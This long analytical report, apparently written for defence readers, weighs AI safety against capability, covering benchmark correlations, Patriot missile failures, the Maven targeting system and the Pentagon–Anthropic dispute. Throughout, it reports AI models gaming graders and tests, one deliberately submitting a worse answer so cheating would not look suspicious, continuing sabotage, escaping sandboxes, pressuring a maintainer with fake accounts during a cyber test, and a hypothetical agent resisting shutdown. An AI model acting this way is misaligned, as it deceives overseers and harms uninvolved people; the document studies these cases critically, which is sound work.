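Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made a broad comparison of this sort. They suspected that many supposed tests of safety really measure general ability, so that a developer could train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. "Safetywashing" is their name for this. They checked their suspicion mainly on 26 chat models, in three steps:

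1. Collect each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and put them on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of the 12 tests that spreads the models furthest apart, which statisticians call the first principal component. Each model's total is its capability score.
3. Give the same models a safety test, scored so that higher always means safer, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

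The single capability score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one ability test usually did well on the others. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.6, and Llama-3 70B scored 4.6.

For the third step, the researchers used Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of them have a difference of 1, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relationship. Only the order counts, so a high correlation can go with a very small improvement in safety.

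### What rose with capability and what fell

The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, which is a rough reference point for a high correlation. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. The table shows some of their results.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognises what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
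| ANLI | Copes with text chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Calibration error | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids doing harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
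| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (cyber) | Lacks knowledge that could help a cyberattack | −0.86 |

Scores on about half the safety tests in the study correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that those tests mostly measure ability, but someone who believes that safety and capability support each other could cite the same figures as evidence. The content of the tests supports Ren and colleagues' conclusion. Questions about common misconceptions test factual knowledge, ETHICS tests knowledge of what people consider wrong, and the ARMOR questions test knowledge of the law of war.

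MT-Bench is the test in the table that Ren and colleagues classify under alignment, but it scores whether people would like an answer, and people like competent answers. Christiano defines alignment only by what a model is trying to do, so MT-Bench can't separate alignment in that sense from skill.

Tests of what models tend to do were less reassuring. More capable chat models were more sycophantic, which is a serious fault in a system that briefs an opinionated commander. They also did somewhat more harm in the adventure games, although scores varied little between models. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may correlate with capability while scores on tests of conduct don't, but they warn that this should be measured for each test, not assumed.

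How to read the last row depends on who will use the model. Knowledge that helps a cyberattack counts against the safety of a publicly available model, but a military cyber unit would see that knowledge as part of what it is paying for.

The Brier score, a common measure of how good a set of probabilities is, mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that is 60 per cent sure of every answer and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. A model that is completely sure of every answer and right 90 per cent of the time scores better, at 0.10, although it gives no warning of its mistakes. Across the chat models, good Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while calibration error on its own was hardly related to it. Calibration error is therefore the more useful measure for an intelligence staff that wants to know which answers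 to doubt.

These models are now old, and at least two of the relationships have not held since. Sycophancy has fallen between some recent generations. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a large improvement in resistance to jailbreaks. Staff at the institute, a UK government body that tests leading models, once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. For a later generation they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. They still found a way round every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore seems to depend heavily on how much work a developer puts into it.

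### Rich and poor developers

Developers with more money can buy both more capability and more safety. That alone could make the two correlate across the market, even if every developer faced a trade-off between them. In this invented example, two developers can each release a cautious or a bold version of their model.

| Version | Capability | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rich developer, bold | 90 | 70 |
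| Rich developer, cautious | 80 | 80 |
| Poor developer, bold | 50 | 30 |
| Poor developer, cautious | 40 | 40 |

Suppose a rich developer and a poor developer each make two versions of a model, and each developer's second version scores 10 points higher on capability and 10 points lower on safety than its first. Spearman's correlation between safety and capability across the four versions is still 0.6, because both of the rich developer's versions score higher on both measures than either of the poor developer's. A ministry that switches from the poor developer to the rich one gets a model that is both safer and more capable. If it then asks the rich developer to relax the safety training, it has to trade safety for capability, despite the positive correlation across the four versions.

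Spending clearly matters for capability. Among models without chat training, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between capability and the computing used in training. They didn't measure spending on safety, so nobody can adjust their results for it. Comparing stages of one model's training avoids this problem because the developer is the same throughout.

### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

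Capability training can itself create misalignment. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, rewards for cheating led to sabotage, but the researchers had given the model information about how to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines a training run that OpenAI used to make its o3 model more capable. The paper's researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar faults.

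The researchers were looking for reward-seeking, which they define as a model's tendency to base its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is usually a program that scores the model's work during training. A reward-seeking model and one that aims to do what its developers intend will act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make the model believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers intended.

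The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as staff memos, news articles and training manuals, to teach the model what the grader and OpenAI's leadership preferred. They did not put these preferences in the prompt because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then promised a supervisor to be honest, and worked on a coding task that they could complete only by breaking the promise.

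| Stage of o3's training | Broke promise, grader rewards completion (%) | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. The researchers also tested trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. The grader's influence tended to grow during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and a made-up European law changed little. To check their method, they trained three other models to please a known party, and on simple programming tasks the method identified the right party each time.

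These stages of o3 had no safety training, so they show the effect of capability training alone, not how a finished product behaves. The tasks all involved code, where a model can easily guess what the grader checks. The documents may also have had their own effects, since both sets made the early model break fewer promises. Still, a change from 16 to 78 points is large, and no one was trying to produce it.

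Deliberately training models to cheat strengthened the tendency further. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

A reward-seeking model that summarises reports for targeting might do excellent work during trials, when someone checks its summaries against the originals. In the field there may be no grader, and Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing then keeps such a model's behaviour in line with what its developers intended. Retraining might only teach the model more about what the graders check.

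Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers do more of this training, because tracking the grader's preferences scores well on many kinds of task. More varied training might favour it for the same reason. If a model does 1,000 exercises of one kind, training has 1,000 chances to reinforce a trick that works only on that kind. If the exercises are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each such trick gets only 10 chances, while working out what the grader wants can still be reinforced in all 1,000. Doing the task as intended is also a general strategy, so variety would do harm mainly where graders are easy to fool. Variety can also help, as more varied safety training did in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment.

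#### Cheating distorts the capability score too

Cheating on tests makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. If a model solves 60 tasks out of 100 and cheats on another 10, a careless tester will record a score of 70. A comparison based on such scores will then show the model as more capable but less honest, even though the extra 10 points came from the dishonesty. A military or security force that buys on test scores alone could pay for capability the model doesn't have.

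Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating that the evaluation group METR had recorded for any public model, at least in METR's standard agent set-up. OpenAI gives this general model to approved cyber defenders. Højmark and colleagues also cite a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A less capable model might have cheated as readily but would probably have hidden it less well.

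### Successive versions of Claude

Anthropic released several models in 2026 and published test results for each, so models from the same company can be compared. For a time, its more capable models also seemed better aligned. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, with much less sycophancy, but less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models.

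Results for the Mythos line have been more mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview, described a "striking leap" in test scores over the model's predecessor. The model also cheated less in some settings. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's chapter on alignment, researchers gave models tasks to do through a computer's graphical interface and told them not to cheat. Mythos Preview cheated 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 31.6 per cent for the older Opus 4.6.

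The models ranked in the opposite order on AISI's sabotage test. AISI had them act as research agents inside an AI company and checked whether they would continue sabotage already in progress. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 per cent of cases and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did. A buyer who read only one of these results would be misled about which model was safer.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also probably its greatest alignment risk. Both can be true because people give a better model more work and more access. Suppose an old model oversteps its instructions once in 1,000 tasks and a new one does so once in 4,000. If a force gives the new model ten times as many tasks, it will have two and a half times as many incidents. Each incident may also do more harm if the new model has access to more systems.

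Later releases also improved in some respects and got worse in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, rated it slightly below Mythos Preview on alignment, though it resisted planted instructions better than any earlier Claude model in one test. Mythos 5.1 was stronger at cyber work, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure. It more often obeyed standing instructions to assert things it knew were false, which a unit that runs deception operations might consider an advantage.

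#### The July 2026 incident

Mythos 5 produced one of the clearest cases of a capable model exceeding its authority. AISI was testing its hacking skills in an exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

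In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Such an attack reaches its target through software the target relies on. A military unit that attacked an uninvolved developer during an exercise could cause a diplomatic crisis, and its commander would not excuse the attack because the model was technically capable.

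#### Better at finding flaws, less likely to overstep

Mythos 5.2, released in November, is the best evidence that safety and capability can improve together. Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox to see whether it would use credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The test comes close to measuring what a cyber commander would want to know, which is whether the model stays on the systems it has permission to use.

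Mythos 5.2 was also more skilled than Mythos 5.1. A Mozilla engineer who used it to search the Firefox browser for flaws said it roughly doubled the earlier model's results. When Anthropic asked models to rediscover 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent. Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in 3.3 per cent of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, so models can differ in hacking skill without differing much in restraint.

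There was no obvious loss of speed either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models are up to 30 per cent faster than version 5.1, at a lower price. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with stronger safeguards for public use. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60 per cent fewer in cyber work. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks gave no protection.

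Customers can see that Mythos 5.2 got better at its work while overstepping much less than the earlier version. This doesn't prove that the alignment tax was zero, because Anthropic changed a great deal between versions, and only Anthropic could know how capable Mythos 5.2 would have been with less safety training.

### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 may have stayed in its sandbox because it suspected that someone was watching. It voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

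The possible effect on a test result is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios and u its rate in the others. The tester observes

sa + (1 − s)u.

Suppose that s was also 96 per cent in Anthropic's sandbox test, and that the model always behaved well when suspicious, so that a was 0. An observed rate of 3.1 per cent would then mean that u was 3.1/4, or about 78 per cent. If suspicion made no difference, u would be 3.1 per cent. The observed rate alone can't rule out the 78 per cent figure, but that figure is a worst case and not an estimate, because the 96 per cent comes from a different set of tests and a model that considers a possibility doesn't necessarily act on it.

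Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the July exercise, run for AISI. In it, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the evaluation. A model may behave better than usual if it believes it is in an alignment test, but may think anything is allowed if it believes it is in a hacking game. Test results could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on which kind of test it thinks it is taking.

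Mythos 5's belief that nothing was real does not fully excuse its attacks either, because it often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. That seems right for military use, since a model that can convince itself that a real network is an exercise is dangerous whatever its motives.

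XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models released after Mythos 5 have behaved better in such tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of the evaluation. The dispute matters to a buyer because better training should carry over to real operations, while good behaviour that depends on suspecting a test may not. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes how a model that had cooperated in tests might collect credentials and resist being shut down once it was defending a real network. This case is hypothetical, but organisations already give AI agents broad access to networks for such work.

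Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs through fine-tuning partly to get around the problem, and they think the method could be used to study other tendencies. However, it doesn't always avoid the problem. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer.

Checks based on records of real use are harder for a model to recognise. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found certain incidents in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it covered. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task in those cases and had no independent goal. That rate could still mean nearly 100 incidents per million outputs. On a classified network, the force would probably have to do this monitoring itself.

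## The record of AI in military use

Armed forces relied on automated weapons for decades before language models existed, and official inquiries have explained why some failed. The US Army's Patriot, which finds aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down, is a useful example because it has failed in opposite ways. In 1991 a Patriot battery didn't fire at an incoming missile, and in 2003 Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft.

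### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never engaged it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

Once the radar has detected a missile, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. It then examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the rest. University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* puts the resulting error at about 0.000000095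 seconds per tick. Over 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks, this adds up to about 0.34 seconds.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could no longer track a Scud after about 20 hours of running, when its range gate had shifted by 50 per cent. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

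The soldiers died because programmers had only partly corrected Patriot's timing error. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* points out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by the same amount, the errors cancel. A slow clock alone should therefore have done no harm. But when programmers adapted Patriot to fast missiles, they wrote a more accurate time conversion and put it in only some of the half-dozen places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a time with the old error from one without it, which left the full error of a third of a second.

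Restarting the computer reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds, so a restart every eight hours would have put the battery out of action for about 0.3 per cent of the time. Nobody told the crew that they needed to restart it. Israeli forces had attached data recorders to their Patriots and reported the drift on 11 February. American commanders had declined to use recorders because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. On 21 February the Army's Patriot office warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day late, because wartime transport took time to arrange.

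This case supports both sides of the argument about safety and speed. Reliability was part of the battery's military value, and American commanders avoided a measurement that would have protected it because they wanted to keep the battery available. But the Army had already released a fix, and delivering it faster would have saved lives.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

The Army did not restrict Patriot after Dhahran. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army came out of the 1991 war overconfident about Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

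On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal, and its own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, but the board of inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The battery's crew had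 also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had crews keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so it would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. Radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered launchers to ready, intending only that the crews prepare, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot. The standby order was a safety constraint that somewhat reduced the force's readiness, and it failed because the officer either didn't know or didn't remember that a ready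 launcher would fire automatically.

#### How a rare error becomes a common one

Against missiles, Patriot did well. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. Let N be the number of friendly flights, f the chance that Patriot fires on any one of them and M the number of enemy missiles it engages. The share of engagements that are against friends is

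Nf/(Nf + M).

Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights make f only about 1 in 20,000, but with M at 9, the share is 2/11, or 18 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, f would have to fall to about 1 in 450,000. With the same system, the share would be far lower under a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, the situation that the panel thought suited its automatic procedures.

Eleven engagements are too few for a precise estimate. If they are treated as a random sample, 2 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 52 per cent. The public record is also limited, because the panel's full report is classified and US Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

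#### What the shootdowns cost

The Patriot shootdowns killed three airmen, and the force then lost most of the use of a weapon that worked. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred its crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask for permission. Hawley writes that this took Patriot "out of the fight", and that luckily no more missiles came. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve every shot.

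The Patriot case is the best historical support for the claim that a force benefits from a system only as far as it can trust that system with authority. The permission to use Patriot changed between March and April, even though its ability to intercept missiles stayed the same.

Safeguards have worked in at least one cyber weapon. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) reports that Stuxnet, designed to damage Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its built-in safeguards prevented collateral damage. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine in 2017, had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion of damage around the world. The two programs had different makers and purposes, so comparing them can't show whether Stuxnet's safeguards made it less effective.

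### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to a Washington Post report carried in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Three people familiar with the system told the Post that it supplied targets and priorities in real time, according to an extract in OODA Loop.

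Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that Maven also recommends weapons based on stockpiles and past results, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. These are functions of the whole platform, and Claude is only one part of it, which is why Defense One (2026) objects to accounts of a "Claude-based system" at Central Command. The 1,000 targets therefore came from Maven and its users, and can't be credited to or blamed on Claude alone.

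Estimates of the gain in speed vary with the baseline. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the first day's pace at ten times what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Either increase would be a large gain if the targets were correct.

In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified 60 per cent of objects correctly and human analysts 84 per cent. These are the latest public figures on its accuracy. If Maven's users examined 1,000 objects in the time that analysts alone would need for 100, and accepted every identification, they would get 600 right and 400 wrong, while the analysts would get 84 right and 16 wrong. Maven's users would make about seven times as many correct identifications and 25 times as many errors. This example is not an estimate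 for Iran, because Maven has changed since 2024 and staff are supposed to check its output. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody, inside or outside the programme, can state how many of Maven's identifications in that campaign were correct.

Pentagon doctrine requires staff to positively identify a target, weigh the expected harm to civilians against military necessity and get a legal review before a commander approves a strike. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but a large staff can work on many at once. If each target took 30 minutes of one person's time, 63 people on eight-hour shifts could do the work. At 5,000 targets a day, the rate Project Maven says it has since reached, it would take more than 300 people. Staff may also have reviewed many of the first day's targets before the war, but the totals don't show how carefully staff reviewed targets.

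The campaign and its strike count also don't show what would have happened without Maven. Commanders might have struck fewer targets and chosen them better, or they might have struck the same ones more slowly and lost more aircraft.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported on 23 October that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry and that AI's role remained unresolved. David Petraeus, a retired general, gave his opinion that a human had made the final decision.

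Public knowledge of AI's role comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September about the unpublished inquiry. They named flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI as contributing causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives more of the officials' account. American intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noted the change in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

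A month before Bloomberg's report, Kane and Chaudhry thought the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a discrete AI error. Their view is compatible with Bloomberg's report. If the officials are right, Maven passed on a false entry that it could not correct, and people relied on Maven for a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform. No investigation has publicly established that Claude had any part in selecting the school.

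If that account is right, better alignment would not have saved the school. A model that followed the laws of war as closely as it could might still have recommended the site if the old entry was its only information. Comparing the entry with recent images might have prevented the strike, and would not have weakened the campaign, since destroying a school brought no military gain.

### Defence safety standards

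Engineers had standards for judging dangerous systems long before anyone spoke of AI alignment. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of "AI safety" has displaced these standards and that language models fall far short of them.

In the older sense, a safe system poses no more than a tolerable risk to people, the environment or important equipment. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can, minimise the rest and judge the remaining risk against set thresholds. Testers verify that the system meets its specification, then validate that it does its job where people will use it. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for one particular use.

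Safety integrity levels are one way to express a threshold. Each sets a maximum probability that a safety function fails when needed. They don't strictly apply to recognising objects in images, but the table uses them as a rough benchmark for the 2024 figures. If a share e of identifications is wrong and reviewers catch a share h of those errors, the share of all identifications that are uncaught errors is e(1 − h). The last two columns show how large h must be to meet each level.

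| Level | Maximum chance of failure (%) | Errors reviewers must catch if 40% are wrong (%) | Errors reviewers must catch if 16% are wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 99.75 | 99.4 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99.975 | 99.94 |

At 60 per cent accuracy, Maven would need very good reviewers to reach even the second level. But unaided analysts, at 84 per cent, don't reach the first level either. Khlaaf and Myers West reject comparisons with human performance because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to treat equal accuracy as equal safety, but the comparison still matters because a commander who rejects Maven needs someone else to identify targets.

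In a separate comment on Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations with the Pentagon, Khlaaf says that generative AI is often only 50 per cent accurate. She also says that the line between a system that advises on targets and one that attacks them is superficial, because the person in between tends to defer to the machine. Kane and Chaudhry cite a test called HalluLens, in which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. A model inside Maven works from material that the system supplies, so its error rate may be quite different. Khlaaf and Myers West also wrote in 2025 that such models can't solve tasks unlike their training data. That claim is too strong for the models of late 2026. These objections don't weaken their demand for evidence about the particular use, because a targeting cell can't work out from a better average score how often the system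 will be wrong about the cell's own district.

#### Whether "AI safety" displaced the older standards

As evidence of displacement, Khlaaf and Myers West show how developers have changed the meaning of established terms. For example, some developers claim in their safety cases that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", without quantifying the claim or specifying a use. An official who approves systems could mistake such a document for the kind of safety case that a military supplier has to provide. The association with speculative risks also makes safety easier to dismiss. Khlaaf and Myers West quote Vice President JD Vance, who said that countries would win in AI by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety", and they reply that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable.

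The evidence that the vocabulary changed is good. It is harder to show that the new vocabulary lowered the Pentagon's standards, because officials were also openly cutting test staff and waiving rules to move faster. A military agent needs the newer tests as well as the older ones, because the newer tests check for dangers that the older ones were not designed to find, such as Mythos 5's attack on an uninvolved software project in July.

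#### The reply from those who want speed

In its January strategy, the Pentagon says that delay is the greater danger. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves accept that agreeing on tolerable risks for a new technology can take years or decades, which supports the Pentagon's view because a force at war can't wait that long.

In his CNAS article, Paul Scharre supports the emphasis on speed but denies that ethics policies are what hold the Pentagon back. He blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change, and says work on assurance (evidence that systems do what they should) will have to catch up.

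Kane and Chaudhry reached a similar view in War on the Rocks in August 2026. They call removing old barriers necessary and overdue, but find that the Pentagon dismantled much of its old test system without replacing it. Hegseth halved the operational testing office's staff and gave it seven days to carry out the cut. The Responsible AI Office began to design better evaluations in the spring, then lost staff to buyouts and an order to return to the office. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to assign responsibility, but the Pentagon missed the deadline for all three. It relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide for their own products.

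Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, but the missed deadlines and staff cuts don't depend on anyone's opinion of those risks. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay universities and federally funded research centres to compare each new model with human analysts on classified data. They also want the centres to measure how closely operators check a model's output when working at the pace of a real campaign.

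### Whether trust follows reliability

That last measurement matters because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre complained of crews' "absolute trust in automation" and asked for a study. Army researchers spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry files, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

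*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but that this information never reached the operators' training or procedures. It also reports that crews practised fixed drills and that the Army often put inexperienced people in key posts. Crews couldn't match their trust to the system's reliability because nobody had told them where it was unreliable. This was a case study with no comparison group, so it can't show how well crews would have performed with that information. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in a paper written in 1992, which a senior investigator later said predicted everything that happened.

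Crews would have learned little about such errors from experience alone. If an error occurred on about one flight in 20,000, a crew that watched 500 friendly flights would have had roughly a 2 per cent chance of seeing one. Crews learn about failures that rare only if trainers stage them. The Army has since added such incidents to its training, but Hawley reported in 2017 that it had not lengthened the training substantially. He also reported that crews in tests still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

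Patriot had been dependable against missiles but not at telling aircraft from missiles, so the sensible response was to trust it only with the first job. Crews had trusted it with both before April 2003, and afterwards the Air Force stopped trusting it with either. Hawley warns that too little trust is also dangerous, because people who insist on approving every shot can't keep up with a large missile attack.

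The most detailed public account of human review of AI-recommended targets concerns Israel's Lavender system, which flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to an investigation by +972 Magazine, cited by Kane and Chaudhry, officers put its error rate at 10 per cent and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each name. At those rates, about 3,700 people would have been flagged by mistake, and reviewing the whole list would have taken about 206 hours. Spending ten minutes on each name would have taken about 6,200 hours, or 26 people working eight hours a day for 30 days. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report. If the figures are roughly right, the officers knew how unreliable the system was and still didn't check its output more closely, so telling people a system's error rate may not be enough to make them act on it.

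## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, the day before the Iran campaign began, Hegseth announced that he was excluding Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain. The dispute was over Anthropic's restrictions on use and how far a military can depend on a supplier that insists on them.

### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, the version for national security work, and in July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither side disputes it.

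Military users had looser terms than the public. By January 2026 they could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Throughout, the terms had banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike by itself.

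Both bans existed only in the contract. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored the Pentagon's prompts for risk, but the tool could not block an answer. Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores, so it would probably not have known if an officer had broken the terms.

### From negotiation to ban

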